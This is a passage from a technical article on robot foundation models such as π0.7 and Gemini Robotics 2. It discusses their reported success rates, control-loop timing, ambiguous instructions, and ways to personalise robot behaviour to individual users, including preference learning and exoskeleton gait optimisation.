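π0.7 learned from several kinds of robots in laboratories and homes, as well as from videos of people and material from the web. Its training data also include failures and recordings of earlier models at work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, from Google DeepMind, learned from thousands of tasks on three types of robot, plus text, images and video from the internet. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports comparisons on a benchmark of 230 tasks, which the team ran on real robots.

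Parada introduced the next version in July 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, and announced another that November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The table combines Ai and colleagues' results with Google's figures for version 2, which come from Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. The developers measured all of these rates themselves.

| Model and robot | Task | Success rate |
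|---|---|---|
| π0.7, various robots | Tasks in the training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, various robots | New tasks, or tasks new to that robot | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, two arms with grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Picking objects off a shelf | 76.3% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Picking objects off the floor | 45.7% |
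| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

The π0.7 model folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control.

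Outsiders have had more doubts about another demonstration, in which a robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that one public dataset used in training shows a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Ai and colleagues themselves say it is hard to determine which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) adds that there is no widely accepted benchmark for checking the company's claims.

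Figure has published demonstrations without success rates. In its *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help. One successful run shows that the robot can do the job, but not how often it succeeds.

Even if every figure is right, these tests measure whether a robot can do what somebody has clearly asked for. They are strong evidence that imitation solves the problem of movement, which planning over goals largely doesn't address. They provide little evidence about how well such a robot would serve a user whose wishes it has to work out.

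### The time left for a search

A robot that needs commands more often has less time to compare possible user goals before each one. At 200 commands a second, a program has 5 milliseconds (1,000/200) per command. The table shows the same calculation for Figure's and Physical Intelligence's systems.

| Decision | How often | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02: balance and contact | 1,000 times a second | 1 ms |
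| Helix: movement of the body | 200 times a second | 5 ms |
| π0.7: one motor command | 50 times a second on most robots | 20 ms |
| Helix: understanding the scene and instruction | 7–9 times a second | 111–143 ms |
| π0.7: a new set of commands | After every 15 or 25 commands | 300 or 500 ms |
| π0.7: a new picture of the next subgoal | After 4 seconds, or when the step changes | Up to 4,000 ms |

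π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds for one calculation in its simplest form, and up to 127 when it also processes earlier images and subgoal pictures. Both figures are for a powerful data-centre processor. The model is thus too slow to compute each command separately, and manages only because it computes a whole second of movement at once.

Ai and colleagues trained the network to tolerate a delay of up to 240 milliseconds between receiving images and delivering commands. That is enough time to run the network six times in a row at its fastest, or once at its slowest. Running it once for each of ten possible goals would take at least 380 milliseconds, even without simulating any of the user's replies. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers customers access to the company's models over the internet. When customers use the models this way, the connection takes up some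 of the 240 milliseconds. If a round trip took 60 milliseconds, there would be time for only four of the fastest runs.

The control rate rules out a deep search that runs a large network at every branch, but it still allows a robot to keep a belief about the user's goal. Updating a belief takes very little time, and a processor can handle several goals in parallel. π0.7 already processes two versions of a prompt together when it uses a technique called guidance. Javdani and colleagues' arm could average its costs over three objects while the user was steering because a simple formula gave the cost for each object. π0.7 lacks a cost for each goal, which it would need to compute such an average.

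A robot has much more time to plan when a slow planner sits above a fast controller. In Google's system, one model breaks a request into steps and checks whether each has succeeded, while the vision-language-action model carries them out. According to Innovation Post, the planner in version 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. A robot running π0.7 also keeps moving during the 1.25 seconds that a separate model, running on four processors, needs to draw the next subgoal. In four seconds, a planner could make about 100 calculations of 38 milliseconds each, enough to compare a dozen goals and send the controller a step that suits most of them.

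But the controller follows a mistaken goal until the planner changes it. A hand moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 4 centimetres between updates at Helix's rate of seven a second, and a metre in four seconds. The planner should therefore decide whether the user wants coffee or tea, but the controller has to handle avoiding her fingers.

### An instruction with two meanings

Suppose a red mug and a blue mug stand on a table, and the user says "bring me a mug". In the training data, operators picked the red one in 70% of such scenes. A network that fits these data well allows for both goals, as Kuaishou's video recommender does, but the robot has to make a single movement. π0.7 starts from random numbers, so it can produce different movements from the same images. If it fit the data perfectly, it would reach for the red mug 70% of the time and the blue one 30%.

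A network trained to minimise its average squared error would instead aim at the mean of the two positions. If the mugs are 10 centimetres to the left and right of the centre, with the red one on the left, the mean is 4 centimetres to the left, where there is no mug. Figure trained Helix with what it calls a standard regression loss, so Helix may average positions in this way, although a precise instruction would remove most of the risk.

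Ai and colleagues found a related problem in laundry folding. They trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their folding data, with or without labels for the speed and quality of each recording. Adding slower and sloppier recordings could make a model worse if it was trained without labels, but models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, because the network could distinguish the different ways of folding.

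A policy that can reach for either mug still has no information about which one this user wants. If the user always drinks from the blue mug, the policy's random choice is wrong on 70% of mornings, and that rate doesn't improve over time.

The user could correct the robot, but π0.7 would soon lose the correction because its input includes at most six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart, whereas Kuaishou's recommender draws on years of viewing. A longer memory alone might not help π0.7. An operator who demonstrates a task already knows the goal and goes straight to the right mug, so her recordings contain no examples of a robot keeping both options open or asking which mug to bring. The Minecraft assistant, by contrast, learned to act sensibly under uncertainty by practising with simulated people whose plans it couldn't see.

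If robots always do the same thing in a certain scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore a clear instruction to do something else there. In Physical Intelligence's data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much more reliably than its predecessors. It needed the subgoal pictures to succeed at another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge.

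A planner on the slow layer can resolve some ambiguity by looking up information. When told to pack a suitcase for London, Google's planner checks the user's itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack a rain jacket. The planner can also ask the user, as the breakfast assistants do. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a Google safety benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a robot asks for human help when it is unsure.

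### Steering the policy while it runs

During training, each prompt for π0.7 can include labels giving the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, an operator can set the same labels to request a particular kind of behaviour.

The technique called guidance strengthens such a request. In each round of refinement, the program computes how the network would adjust the draft movement with the labels and without them, and then exaggerates the difference:

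adjustment = with labels + β · (with labels − without labels)

Suppose one number in the draft would rise by 1.0 with the labels and by 0.8 without them. With a β of 1.7, it rises by 1.34. Ai and colleagues used β values between 1.3 and 2.2.

In their experiments, however, they always asked for the highest quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest 15% of recordings for the task. Those settings are reasonable for a test, but an elderly user might want the robot to move more slowly near her, and the policy would not infer that from her flinching. Somebody would have to identify her preference first, and could then easily express it through the controls.

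Similarly, a person can coach the robot through a task with spoken instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Exame reports that the robot succeeded with the air fryer in 5% of attempts without coaching and 95% with it. The recorded instructions can then be used to train a higher-level policy that prompts the robot in place of the person. On five tasks, this policy did about as well as the human coach.

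Coaching needs no demonstrations by remote control, so an ordinary user could do it. She could also coach the robot to do things her way, such as taking the blue mug, but the experiments tested only whether the robot completed the tasks.

### A variable for each user

A system can infer a description of the user and feed it to the policy, rather than wait for instructions. Poddar and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They start from a weakness of ordinary reward learning. If half the users want plates on the left of a shelf and half want them on the right, a single reward model gives both arrangements about the same score, which matches neither group's preference.

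Their method adds a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that represents one user's preferences. An encoder network takes several of that user's choices between pairs of outcomes and produces a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores outcomes for a given z, and a policy trained on those rewards also takes z as input. In simulated control tasks, including rearranging household objects, this method recovered the different users' rewards, whereas a single reward model merged them into one.

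The method combines both designs in this comparison. The distribution over z is a belief about the user's goal, and the researchers also used it to choose informative questions. But the robot acts through one trained policy, which needs only a value of z. Nobody has to list the possible goals beforehand, and the robot doesn't have to search over them as it moves. The designer still needs comparisons from many users and a model of how their choices reflect their preferences.

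In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) say that Poddar and colleagues' method is prone to collapse when feedback is sparse. When it collapses, the encoder produces nearly the same distribution for every user, so z no longer distinguishes between them. Lee, Kweon and colleagues attribute the collapse to inferring each user's preferences in isolation.

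Their own method places users in a shared space of preference styles and gives more weight to clearer evidence, as Spotify's podcast estimates do. It predicted preferences better than competing methods on three datasets, but all three concern text from language models, so its value for robots is untested.

### Fine-tuning on one user's data

The most direct way to personalise a policy is to train it further. Physical Intelligence lets customers fine-tune its models on recordings they upload from their own robots. According to Dutchcowboys, the offline version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, with fewer than 200 examples. These services adapt a model to a company's tasks and machines, but the same process could in principle teach a robot a household's habits.

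Providing two hundred examples at two minutes each would take a user almost seven hours, which is a lot to ask for a preference as small as wanting the blue mug. Fine-tuning also turns the robot back into something like a single-goal policy, so she would have to train it again if she changed her mind. The training data for π0.7 already includes human corrections, but they improve a model that everyone shares.

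### Finding a comfortable way to walk

An explicit belief over a user's preferences worked well for one physical machine, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Tucker and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. Wearers differ in which gait, or way of walking, they find comfortable. They find it hard to rate a gait with a number, but can more easily tell which of two they prefer.

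The program keeps a probability distribution over functions that assign a value to each gait. It assumes that similar gaits have similar values, so one comparison also provides evidence about gaits the user hasn't tried. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one value function from the belief.
2. Let the user walk with the gait that is best under that function.
3. Ask whether she prefers it to the previous gait, and whether she would suggest a change, such as a longer step.
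4. Update the belief.

This is Thompson sampling with comparisons in place of clicks. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer long or short steps, and answers each comparison correctly 80% of the time. Three answers in a row for the longer step multiply the odds of "long" by 4³ = 64 and raise its probability to 98%.

In the experiments, the program consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. A second paper from the same year, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-Dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the method to six features of a gait, such as step length, duration and width. Ten settings for each feature would give a million gaits, too many to compare at once, so the program searches along one line at a time through the space of possible gaits. Six able-bodied people tried it, although the device is meant for people who cannot walk unaided.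 The study did not compare the method with a policy trained on many earlier users.

Thompson sampling worked better for the exoskeleton users than it would have for the film subscriber, who got a poor recommendation whenever the program drew the wrong goal. Someone who wears an exoskeleton regularly can benefit for months from a few awkward trials, whereas the subscriber's mood might last only an evening. The wearer can also repeat a trial under almost the same conditions, so a difference in comfort probably comes from the gait. Such comparisons are harder for a robot that tidies a kitchen, because it rarely faces the same mess twice.

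The slow pace also helped, because the belief changed only between trials and the program had seconds instead of milliseconds to choose the next gait. The exoskeleton's ordinary controller handled each step. Engineers had computed the available gaits in advance to be physically feasible. A bad draw was therefore likely to give the user an uncomfortable walk, whereas a robot free to try any movement might have made her fall.
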